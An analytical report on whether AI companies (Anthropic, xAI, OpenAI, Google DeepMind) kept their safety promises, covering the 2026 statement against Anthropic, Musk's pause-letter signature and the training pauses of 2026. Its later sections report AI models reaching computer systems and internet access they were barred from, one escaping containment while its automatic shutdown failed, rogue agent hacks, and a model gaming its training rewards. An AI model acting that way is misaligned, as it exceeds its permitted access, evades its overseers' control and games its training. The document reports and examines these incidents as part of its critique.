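*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The day before, the Center for AI Safety had released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and its conduct a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". Hendrycks, who still ran the center, had collected Amodei's signature for its 2023 extinction statement, and he collected more than 1,000 signatures for the new statement against Amodei's company. The center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) says it "joined" the coalition, but Hiscott and Hendrycks acknowledge that it led the effort.

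*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the center's three charges against Anthropic. The first is that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. The second is that in February it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. The third is that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

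The charge about investors is the most damaging, because two months earlier Amodei had written that companies should pursue AI's ability to improve itself "very carefully, if at all". The lobbying charge is only partly fair, since Anthropic also supported SB 53 and the Massachusetts audits.

The signers "disagree on almost everything," Hendrycks said. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Soares signed, as did Connor Leahy, US director of the campaign group ControlAI, and David Krueger, an assistant professor in Montreal. All three have long warned of extinction. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed.

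That breadth strengthens the statement's complaint about branding, because someone can accept that complaint without fearing AI. It adds little to the argument from consent, since Verdon presumably does not think building the technology quickly is wrong. Some signers also had commercial or professional ties to Anthropic's competitors. Igor Babuschkin, who cofounded xAI, now runs another AI company, and Hendrycks became xAI's safety adviser in 2023.

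Amodei had already answered much of this in October, when Nathan Calvin of Encode published a similar list of grievances. The list included $500 billion in deals for computing power and Anthropic's remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced Amodei's reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei called the computing deals ordinary business that predated his call for a slowdown, and defended the change to the pause policy as necessary flexibility. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled the draft bill better.

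He also listed safety measures that had cost Anthropic money over the past year. It had delayed its Mythos model, put strict biological safeguards on its products, refused to sell to companies based in China and fought the Pentagon. Mowshowitz agreed that such decisions had been expensive, but he thought other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them.

The list of sacrifices is good evidence that Amodei is sincere, but critics such as Benton and Soares don't accuse him of faking his concern. The list rebuts their criticism only if these sacrifices left people safer than they would have been without Anthropic.

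### The benefits of AI and the cost of delay

Taking a risk is reckless only if the risk is unjustifiable, and the executives think theirs is justified. Few people blame an ambulance driver who runs a red light, even though he endangers pedestrians without asking them, because the patient may die if he waits.

Amodei (2026) makes a similar case for AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he hopes for enormous advances in biology, neuroscience, economic development and peace. The people at risk would share these benefits, unlike the neighbours of a factory that poisons a river for its shareholders. Delay also harms people, such as Amodei's father, who have not consented to it.

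A rough calculation shows the limits of this reply. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI prevented all of those deaths from the day it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would result in 60 million deaths. With 8.3 billion people alive, cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 83 million lives on average. The delay would therefore be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points. With a more realistic estimate of AI's benefits, or if future generations count too, a smaller reduction would be enough.

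Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong", according to AP's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* (2026). If he is right, the benefits of AI are a good reason to build it eventually, but not at the current speed.

### Whether a company lowers the total risk

The executives' other defence is that the size of the risk depends on who builds AI. Amodei told Calvin that Anthropic's efforts to raise the industry's standards are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier". If he is right, and if a less careful company would otherwise take Anthropic's place, then Anthropic reduces a danger people already face, and they would have little reason to refuse their consent.

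But adding a competitor also speeds up the race. In this invented example, a careful company and its rival are equally likely to build superintelligence first, and the careful company is half as likely to cause a catastrophe if it does.

| Situation | Risk if the careful company is first | Risk if the rival is first | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival works alone | – | 20% | 20% |
| Both compete, at the same pace as before | 10% | 20% | 15% |
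| Both compete, and haste raises each risk by half | 15% | 30% | 22.5% |

A company that is twice as careful as its rival makes the world safer only if the race it joins raises each risk by less than a third. A larger increase would leave everyone in more danger.

How much a careful builder can achieve depends on how hard alignment is. Bensinger and colleagues expect extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. If they are right, replacing a careless builder with a careful one changes little, and the lost time matters a great deal. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic looks great if the problems are difficult but its approach can solve them, and that things look grim for everyone if it can't.

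There is some evidence that Anthropic has improved its rivals' safety practices. OpenAI published a safety framework three months after Anthropic did, and AP reported that Altman quickly matched Amodei's promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company. CA23, a harsh critic of Anthropic, writes in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026) that it has probably made some competitors safer. But CA23 believes Anthropic plans to reach the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use its lead over rivals for alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. Benton says competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and Anthropic is one of the main competitors.

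Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, argues in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that people who think their company will do more good than its rivals have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and can justify compromises on safety to do so. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on more capable models. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later decided that pushing the frontier forward was desirable. Zarkesh still believes that Amodei cares immensely about the world, but left the company partly because of growing doubt that Anthropic's existence made the world better off.

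## Elon Musk, the pause letter and xAI

When Elon Musk signed the pause letter in March 2023, he already had an AI company that the public did not know about. The letter identified him as the head of SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter. Anthropic, by contrast, has never hidden that it builds frontier models.

Business records in Nevada show that Musk founded xAI before he signed the pause letter, though people often reverse the order. In 2026 *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, The Verge's live blog of the OpenAI trial, still described him as signing it "shortly before he incorporated his own xAI".

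Musk started xAI before he asked for a pause, which weakens his best excuse. If he had started it only after asking and seeing every lab refuse, he could say that he had tried the alternative.

### From the Nevada filing to the launch

Musk founded X.AI Corporation on 9 March 2023, according to eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company*. The technology site Verdict reported that he was its only director. The pause letter is dated 22 March, thirteen days later.

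Many registered companies never do anything, but by April there were reports of a serious project. According to eNCA, Insider reported that Musk had bought thousands of expensive processors and hired engineers for AI work at Twitter. *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* (Metz and McBride, 2023) later mentioned a Financial Times report that he was asking investors in Tesla and SpaceX to help pay for an AI start-up. These reports don't establish how many processors he owned on the day he signed the letter, so the evidence that he planned to compete is better than the evidence that he had already begun to train anything.

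Musk also had an old grievance against OpenAI, the company that stood to lose most from a pause. When investors valued it at $20 billion, he texted Altman that he had provided most of its early money and owned none of the company. He called this "a bait and switch", according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI Elon literally wanted us to be for profit*. OpenAI says that he turned down shares. He founded X.AI a few months later.

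Mike Rhodes, who runs a British marketing agency, told Verdict that a cynic might conclude Musk had "missed the boat" on the technology and wanted to hold everyone else back until his own project caught up. The letter's terms would have suited such a plan, because they called for a pause only on systems more powerful than GPT-4. A newcomer with no model could have spent the six months training one while OpenAI paused.

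Musk announced xAI on 12 July. Its website listed twelve men, including him, most of whom had worked at Google or DeepMind. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, told Metz and McBride that he looked "a little bit askance" at signing the pause letter "while you're trying to accelerate your own effort". Hoffman had his own stake, since he had co-founded a rival company, Inflection AI, and had sat on OpenAI's board, but his criticism rests on dates that anyone can check.

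The website also named Dan Hendrycks as an adviser, six weeks after his Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement. Hendrycks reportedly took a salary of one dollar and no shares. A safety researcher can do useful work inside a company he worries about, but a company accused of hypocrisy also benefits from listing a well-known critic of the industry on its website, whatever it pays him.

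| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 March | Musk founds X.AI in Nevada |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March | Date on the pause letter |
| April | Reporters find the Nevada filing |
| 16 June | Musk says he never expected anyone to agree to a pause |
| 12 July | Musk announces xAI |
| 18 August | xAI finishes its first internal model, Grok-0 |
| 22 September | Six months have passed since the date on the letter |
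| 4 November | xAI unveils the chatbot Grok |

### Musk's explanations in 2023

Musk first explained his signature that June at VivaTech, a technology conference in France. He said he had not thought anyone would agree to a pause, but "for the record I just want to say, 'I think we should pause'". Mollman reported that Musk also repeated his call for strong regulation and warned that the outcome could be catastrophic if people were careless with AI.

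In July Musk justified starting xAI by saying that pausing AI did not "seem realistic". He wanted to "create a third option" in a race that others were leading, according to *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026). In November, the month Grok appeared, he said he had known that the pause letter would be "futile" and had signed it to be on record as recommending a pause.

These remarks are consistent with each other, and his low expectations were reasonable. Even Geoffrey Hinton thought a pause made no sense, because the research would continue in China. Aidan Gomez, who ran the AI company Cohere, called the idea "not plausibly implementable".

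If Musk is telling the truth, his explanation also undermines Rhodes's theory, because he could not have been counting on the letter to give him six months to catch up while expecting every rival to ignore it. But he offered this explanation only after the rivals had ignored the letter. It also means his signature is almost no evidence of what he was willing to do, since he was recommending a sacrifice that he did not expect anyone, including himself, to make.

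A more respectable version of the defence is that the letter asked every lab to stop together. Someone can want a rule for everybody without following it alone, just as a person can vote for higher taxes without sending the government extra money. Musk could have made this argument convincingly in March 2023 by announcing that he had a new AI company and that it would join any pause the others accepted. He would have risked almost nothing by announcing this if he was sure they would refuse.

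### Whether Grok broke the letter's terms

Musk's most literal defence is that xAI did not breach the letter's terms. *Grok This*, a 2023 post on the blog Pixel Envy, rejects this defence but concedes that the letter called for a six-month pause and Grok came out after seven months. The letter also addressed systems more powerful than GPT-4, while xAI placed Grok between GPT-4 and its weaker predecessor, GPT-3.5.

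The training dates matter more than the release date, since the letter asked labs to stop training and did not mention releases. *Timeline of xAI*, an online chronology, dates the completion of Grok-0 to 18 August, five months after the letter. xAI described the Grok it released in November as the best it could do "with 2 months of training", so that work probably also began before the six months were over. xAI was therefore training models during the proposed pause. But Grok-0 only approached the performance of Meta's Llama 2, and the released version was still weaker than GPT-4. Musk therefore did not break the letter's terms in 2023, because the pause applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4.

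The letter also said that labs should develop powerful systems only once "we are confident that their effects will be positive", and it asked them to write shared safety rules during the proposed pause, which they never did. In August 2024 xAI released Grok-2 and claimed that it beat GPT-4 Turbo, an improved GPT-4, in tests of mathematics, coding and science. The company released the model without a research paper or a model card, the document in which developers normally describe how they tested a model and what its risks are.

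*Grok This* objects, more simply, that someone who shared the letter's worries about unpredictable AI would not have advertised a chatbot with a "rebellious" streak that answers "spicy" questions. This is a fair comment on Musk's attitude, but a rude chatbot is very different from the dangers the letter described.

### His warnings and the California bill

Musk feared AI long before he founded xAI. In October 2014 he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably the biggest threat to humanity's existence, and compared building it to "summoning the demon". Soon afterwards he donated $10 million to safety research. He had no AI laboratory to promote when he first spoke, and neither did Altman when he wrote his blog posts in 2015. Musk has also warned of the threat more consistently than Altman, whose tone softened while he was raising money.

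The best evidence that Musk would accept limits on himself comes from August 2024, when California's legislature was about to vote on SB 1047. He wrote on X that the decision was a tough call and would upset some people, but that the state should probably pass the bill.

Musk's support could have hurt xAI, which had begun training Grok-3 a month earlier on 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips. A model of that size would very probably have passed the bill's $100 million threshold. Cynics can answer that a rule that slows everyone hurts a trailing company less than the leaders, and that writing a post is easy. Even so, Musk publicly backed a specific bill that would have bound his own company, which Altman and Hassabis did not do in California that year.

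Musk's treatment of xAI's legal status supports the charge of hypocrisy. He had set the company up as a benefit corporation, whose directors must consider the public good as well as shareholders' profits. Nevada records that CNBC obtained in 2025 show that xAI had given up this status by 9 May 2024. At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its promise to serve the public. Outsiders can rarely enforce a benefit corporation's duties, so xAI may not have behaved very differently without the status. But for the same reason, keeping it would have restricted the company very little.

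### More chips and fewer safeguards

Later that May xAI raised $6 billion, and another $6 billion in December. Between the two rounds it built Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. According to *Timeline of xAI*, the company built the site in 122 days and switched it on in September 2024 with 100,000 chips, then planned to double the number. Musk called it the most powerful AI training system in the world.

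xAI's models also grew. The first Grok had 314 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. In June 2026, Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) reported that xAI had finished training a version with 1.5 trillion, nearly five times as many as the first Grok and about three times as many as the model its customers were then using. Parameter counts are only a rough guide to ability, but xAI is clearly trying to build larger models as quickly as it can.

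xAI's safety work did not keep up. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In January 2026 it let users digitally undress people in photographs. It also generated explicit images of children, as Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) noted. Downloads of the Grok app peaked at 20 million that month and had fallen by more than half by May.

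A former employee told The Verge that many colleagues had become disillusioned with Grok's sexual content and lack of safety standards, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Another former employee said, "There is zero safety whatsoever in the company," and added that Musk had deliberately pushed for a less restricted model because he regarded safety measures as censorship. Half of the founders had left by then. Musk said some of them had gone in a reorganisation meant to speed up work.

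The two former employees are anonymous and may have left on bad terms, and "zero" is an exaggeration, since xAI does publish some safety documents. The offensive posts and sexual images show what the company did when a safeguard conflicted with a feature users wanted, but not how it would handle a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. Given Musk's warnings since 2014, one would expect xAI to be the most cautious of the large AI companies, but former employees described a company that treated caution as a nuisance.

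In February 2026 Musk merged xAI into his rocket company, SpaceX. The next month he wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). SpaceX then sold shares to the public, so the AI business now has ordinary shareholders who expect a profit.

### His testimony against OpenAI

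Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI reached a jury in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. He accused Altman and others of turning a charity into a business. During cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked Musk about his own businesses. Musk agreed that xAI was for-profit and had not made its latest models open source, according to The Mendocino Voice.

On 30 April Savitt asked Musk why he had not disclosed xAI when he signed the pause letter, The Verge's live blog reported. Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" that hundreds of other people had signed.

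That answer does not explain Musk's silence, though it would be a good one if Savitt had accused him of breaking a promise. An open letter shows the public who supports an idea, and readers weigh each name according to what that person stands to gain. Emad Mostaque also signed, but readers already knew that he ran Stability AI and could take that into account. They could not do the same for Musk, the best-known name on the list.

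The charge of hypocrisy is stronger against Musk than against Altman, Hassabis or Amodei. Everyone knew those three ran AI labs when they signed their much vaguer one-sentence statement. Musk specifically asked the labs to stop a race that he was quietly preparing to join. His signature looks bad next to the filing, even though xAI's first models stayed below the letter's limit.

Reuters (2026) reported that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, called it "ironic" that Musk was building a company in the same field despite the risks he described.

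Axios reported that Savitt did not dispute that AI was dangerous, but implied that Musk's concern seemed to grow whenever someone else was in control. The history fits this quite well, since Musk helped found OpenAI when Google was ahead and signed the pause letter when OpenAI was ahead. But a sincere man who trusted himself more than his rivals would behave the same way. Musk's support for SB 1047 is harder for Savitt's account to explain, because the bill would have restricted Musk along with everyone else.

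When Savitt asked whether he had ever posted on Twitter or X about regulating AI, Musk said he did not know off the top of his head, according to *Musk's broader AI safety commitment or lack thereof comes up* (2026). He did not mention his post in favour of the California bill, which was less than two years old. He also admitted that he did not know what "safety cards" are, although xAI issues them, according to *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial*. A chief executive can delegate paperwork, but these documents are among the main ways an AI company tells the public how dangerous its products are.

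OpenAI's lawyers also wanted to question Musk about xAI's safety record. Lopatto and Robertson (2026) reported in The Verge that the judge allowed only a limited line of questioning. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, Sarah Eddy, another of OpenAI's lawyers, asked in her closing argument why a man who believed that advanced AI belonged in an open-source nonprofit had not started one. The jury sided with OpenAI, but it was deciding whether OpenAI had wronged Musk, so its verdict does not settle whether he was a hypocrite in 2023.

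### "Dario is right"

In July 2026 Musk admitted that he had been "clearly wrong" about Anthropic and wrote that no company had released a model as good as its best ones, according to Zimmermann (2026), in *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*. In August SpaceX paid $60 billion for Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers. Musk told Cursor's staff that xAI had "fallen behind" and that he was not used to losing, according to a report in The Information recounted by Pearl (2026), in *Not ‘Used to Losing’*. Later that month he was still explaining why his company needed to build powerful AI before others did, though Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, could make no sense of his reason.

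On 12 September Amodei published his essay calling for slower development. Musk's entire reply on X was "Dario is right," according to *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026). Altman also agreed and matched Amodei's promise to admit outside evaluators. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reports no such promise from Musk.

Musk's position was much the same as when he signed the pause letter. He was behind, he endorsed a slowdown that would hold back the leaders, and he offered nothing of his own, though this time it was public knowledge that he had an AI company. Two days later, President Trump rejected the idea and called its premise a "sick conspiracy". Grech (2026) complained in *Dario Is Right* on 17 September that neither Musk nor Altman had defended the slowdown. Three days of silence prove little, but Musk had supported an unpopular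 safety measure by name in 2024.

Musk's company SpaceX soon missed a chance to show openness when it did not attend a New York City Council hearing on AI safety. It agreed to testify in October after the council raised the possibility of going to court, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Finally Agrees To Testify* (2026).

By then it was harder to tell whether Musk would gain financially from a slowdown. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) reported that Anthropic's stock-market filings in November revealed agreements to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing capacity from SpaceX. Google was renting capacity too. A pause would give Musk's researchers time to catch up, but it might also reduce his customers' need for his chips. He does not seem to have liked renting to them. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026) said he had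 reportedly renamed his AI engineers' group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete" that month.

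## Whether any company paused, 2023 to 2026

The critics' frequent claim that no AI company had ever paused was correct on the public record until August 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic disclosed a partial halt at the end of that month, and OpenAI stopped again in September. None of these general halts lasted more than several weeks, whereas the pause letter had called for at least six months.

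### From GPT-4 to GPT-6

Altman responded to the pause letter at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology event in April 2023. An early draft of the letter had claimed that OpenAI was already training GPT-5. "We are not and won't for some time," Altman said.

OpenAI may therefore have gone through most of the proposed six months without training a more powerful model, which was the letter's central request. But Altman was describing OpenAI's existing schedule. The company kept building on GPT-4, and he said this work raised safety issues that were not covered in the letter. In November 2023 he told the Financial Times that OpenAI was working on GPT-5, and in May 2024 the company announced that it had begun training its next frontier model.

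The table lists some of the main models that the three signers' companies released after GPT-4 and the two statements.

| Year | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.0 | Claude 2 |
| 2024 | GPT-4o, o1 | Gemini 1.5, Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3, Claude 3.5 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5, GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5, Gemini 3 | Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.5 |
| 2026, to September | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Mythos 5 |

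Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Its estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released 28 months later in July 2025, is about 5 × 10²⁶. That is 25 times as much, or roughly a fourfold increase each year. But Epoch thinks GPT-5 took less computation than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, because OpenAI had found it could gain more from reinforcement learning than from a bigger first stage of training.

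OpenAI had revenue of $6.7 billion and an operating loss of $12.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. It therefore spent about $19 billion that quarter, up from $15 billion the quarter before. Its loss for all of 2022 was about $540 million, according to The Information. Only part of OpenAI's spending goes to training, since it also runs its models for customers and pays its staff. Google's parent company, Alphabet, invested $32 billion in buildings and equipment in 2023 and $91 billion in 2025. In February 2026 it told investors to expect at least $175 billion that year.

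### Written promises to stop

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted models into levels by danger and set out the precautions each level required. Anthropic could keep building as long as its precautions kept up. If its models advanced faster than its precautions, it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", whether or not its rivals had stopped (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

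OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December. Under the first version, OpenAI would stop developing any model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards. Under an April 2025 revision, it would still halt development at that threshold until it had worked out suitable safeguards, but might relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework, published in May 2024, was looser. If a model reached a danger threshold before safeguards were ready, the company would put it on hold or take other measures.

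Each company wrote these promises for itself, tested itself against them and could amend them. Anthropic amended its own on 24 February 2026. The new version replaced explicit references to pausing with phrases such as "responsible development", PC Gamer reported. Anthropic would now hold back a dangerous model "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, quoting Axios. Under that condition, a close competitor is enough to release Anthropic from its promise. CA23, who expects any lead to be shorter than a month, would presumably think the promise will seldom apply.

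Anthropic cited competitive pressure and the lack of federal regulation when it scaled back its core safety commitments, according to the headline of TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments* (2026). It had decided that stopping was largely pointless while everyone else kept going. The news site Mentat objected that Anthropic had made the change "amid record fundraising rather than any crisis", and that nothing left in the policy "could ever force the company to stop". Anthropic kept its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, its safety officer and the board's oversight.

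Anthropic also promised to publish more about the risks, and outsiders checked some of this material. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI automating research, and expected the company to revise the public version in response. Outsiders can use a published report to criticise a decision, but publishing it does not oblige the company to change that decision.

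The critics have the stronger argument. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and a promise to stop is only useful if it still applies when stopping would hurt the company. Anthropic gave up the promise without ever announcing a training halt under the old policy.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI's two pauses both followed incidents in which AI models gained access to computer systems or parts of the internet that were supposed to be off limits. The company had a further reason to pause in August. On 7 August it decided that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. As Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, OpenAI had committed in its framework to pausing development at that threshold.

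OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Many jobs involving Astra also stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, although some Astra training already met the new standard and went ahead. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. Forlini reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

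OpenAI did not answer journalists who asked when the slowdown had begun, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). Its statement described the two-week slowdown in the past tense, so it was probably over before the public heard about it.

OpenAI set no date for starting the largest run. It said it first wanted to study smaller runs, check its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment". It did not say how much evidence would be enough, and it kept that decision for itself. Online commenters quoted by 刘 complained that outsiders could not tell a pause for safety from a training run that was going badly. Training problems are hard to rule out for the largest run, about which OpenAI said very little. They are a less likely explanation for Astra, because OpenAI soon released that model and customers rushed to use it.

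The pause came at an awkward time for OpenAI. Anthropic had reported more than $11.5 billion in second-quarter revenue, well ahead of OpenAI, and some of OpenAI's shareholders were disappointed. OpenAI also said its new security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone required extra computing equal to roughly 20 percent of what it monitored. Experts told Forlini that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the July hack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. At its second-quarter rate of spending, OpenAI spent that much in less than two hours. The delay to its research must have cost far more, but OpenAI published no figure.

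Altman softened the effect by saying that new models would still arrive soon and that the pause would affect later ones. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September. That was at most five weeks after the company decided the model might be critically dangerous. OpenAI did stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, but because demand for Astra had left it short of computing power rather than because of safety concerns.

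Reactions to OpenAI's pause were mixed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought the pause was a good sign and could be a model for other labs. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, called it a legitimate effort and said more researchers would have left without it. OpenAI had recently lost its head of safety systems and its head of ethics, so it had a practical reason to reassure its remaining staff. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge called the announcement "the case for safety by press release", according to the technology site tbreak, and asked whether voluntary safeguards could work without government oversight.

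### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

The second pause was wider and shorter than the first. OpenAI stopped one training run on 20 September, after an incident that day. It later extended the halt to "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models (OpenAI's report, quoted in IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). "Inference with tool-use" means running a finished model that can act on other software, for example by browsing or executing code.

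The general halt in training OpenAI's best models lasted about six days, roughly half the period people often give for this pause (20 September to 1 October). KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models*, an Associated Press story, dates the wider decision to Friday 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents involving government websites. Training resumed on 1 October.

OpenAI had said it would resume only after fixing the fault and testing its own systems for others by attacking them. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found several unknown flaws, which the company fixed. It also barred internet access during the training of frontier models. OpenAI did not resume training the model involved in the incident. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned a new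 training run with alignment improvements.

The rules OpenAI had announced a month earlier also worked poorly during the incident. Staff were supposed to pause any suspicious activity they could not explain within 30 minutes. In September the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, TechSpot reported, and staff took another two and a half hours to end the run manually.

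The public learned that OpenAI had resumed training on 23 October, three weeks after it did so, from Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before, the safety groups METR and Redwood Research had reported that a pilot review earlier in the year found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes. OpenAI expects it will need to "hit pause" again.

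### Anthropic's partial halt

On 14 August, four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, disclosed that the company had in fact paused some training. For "several weeks" it had stopped training unreleased models in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises tasks. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still awaiting human review or better monitoring software.

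Anthropic made this decision after reporting its own incidents on 30 July. The halt had lasted several weeks by 31 August, so it was probably under way on 14 August, when the company was arguing that it had no need to pause. Anthropic stopped only part of its training, so the halt does not strictly contradict that argument. But anyone who followed the news in mid-August would have concluded that only OpenAI had stopped something.

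The same post revealed two earlier interruptions. In February Anthropic threw away three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview, which had begun gaming its rewards. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the software behind them, and found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments it was using. Anthropic did not say that training itself had stopped during the freeze.

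Anthropic interrupted more work in the six months after it dropped its promise to pause than it had ever announced interrupting while the promise was in force. It stopped training in 2026 because of evidence that something had already gone wrong. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Roon, an anonymous commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, wrote "Next time let's do it proactively", making this complaint about both companies.

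### Google DeepMind and xAI

Neither Google DeepMind nor xAI has announced a training halt for safety. That doesn't prove they never halted, because Anthropic's example shows that a lab can stop part of its training for weeks without telling anyone. But both companies' public statements suggest they are speeding up.

By August 2026 Google had postponed Gemini 4 twice and missed two dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro. It did so for commercial reasons, because the models were not turning out as well as it had hoped, according to 肖 (2026) in *谷歌AI人事动荡*, on the Chinese site Ifeng. On 5 August Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. "We have to accelerate all this work," Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that day. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) also quoted Koray Kavukcuoglu, who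 took over running the lab day to day and promised "absolute intention and velocity".

Weeks earlier, Hassabis had proposed that frontier labs share each new model with a standards body 30 days before launch and coordinate a slowdown if the body found major risks, Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* reported. He no longer manages Google DeepMind, but while he did, the lab had trouble keeping a less demanding commitment. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused it of breaking its safety commitments, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). The company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing a report on the model's safety.

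At xAI, Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown but did not say that his own company would stop anything.

### Three things called a pause

People use the word "pause" for at least three different things. A company may stop to repair a fault, as an airline grounds a plane with a broken door. It may stop because a model has reached a level of danger that the company specified in advance, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Several companies or countries may also slow down together, on terms that outsiders can check.

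| What stopped | Length | Stated reason | Kind of pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, disclosed 18 August | Security and monitoring had to improve | Mostly repair |
| OpenAI: largest planned reinforcement learning run | No end date given in August | More evidence of alignment needed | Precaution |
| OpenAI: many Astra workloads | Until each met a stricter standard | Possible "Critical" hacking ability | Precaution, in part |
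| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Several weeks in August | Monitoring had to improve after the July incidents | Repair |
| OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use of its best models | About six days, to 1 October | A fault in its restrictions on internet access | Repair |

Companies have clearly paused to fix faults. This is better than carrying on, but it is weak evidence that a company takes the risk of extinction seriously. Any firm whose product had broken into other people's computers would want to fix the problem, if only to avoid lawsuits.

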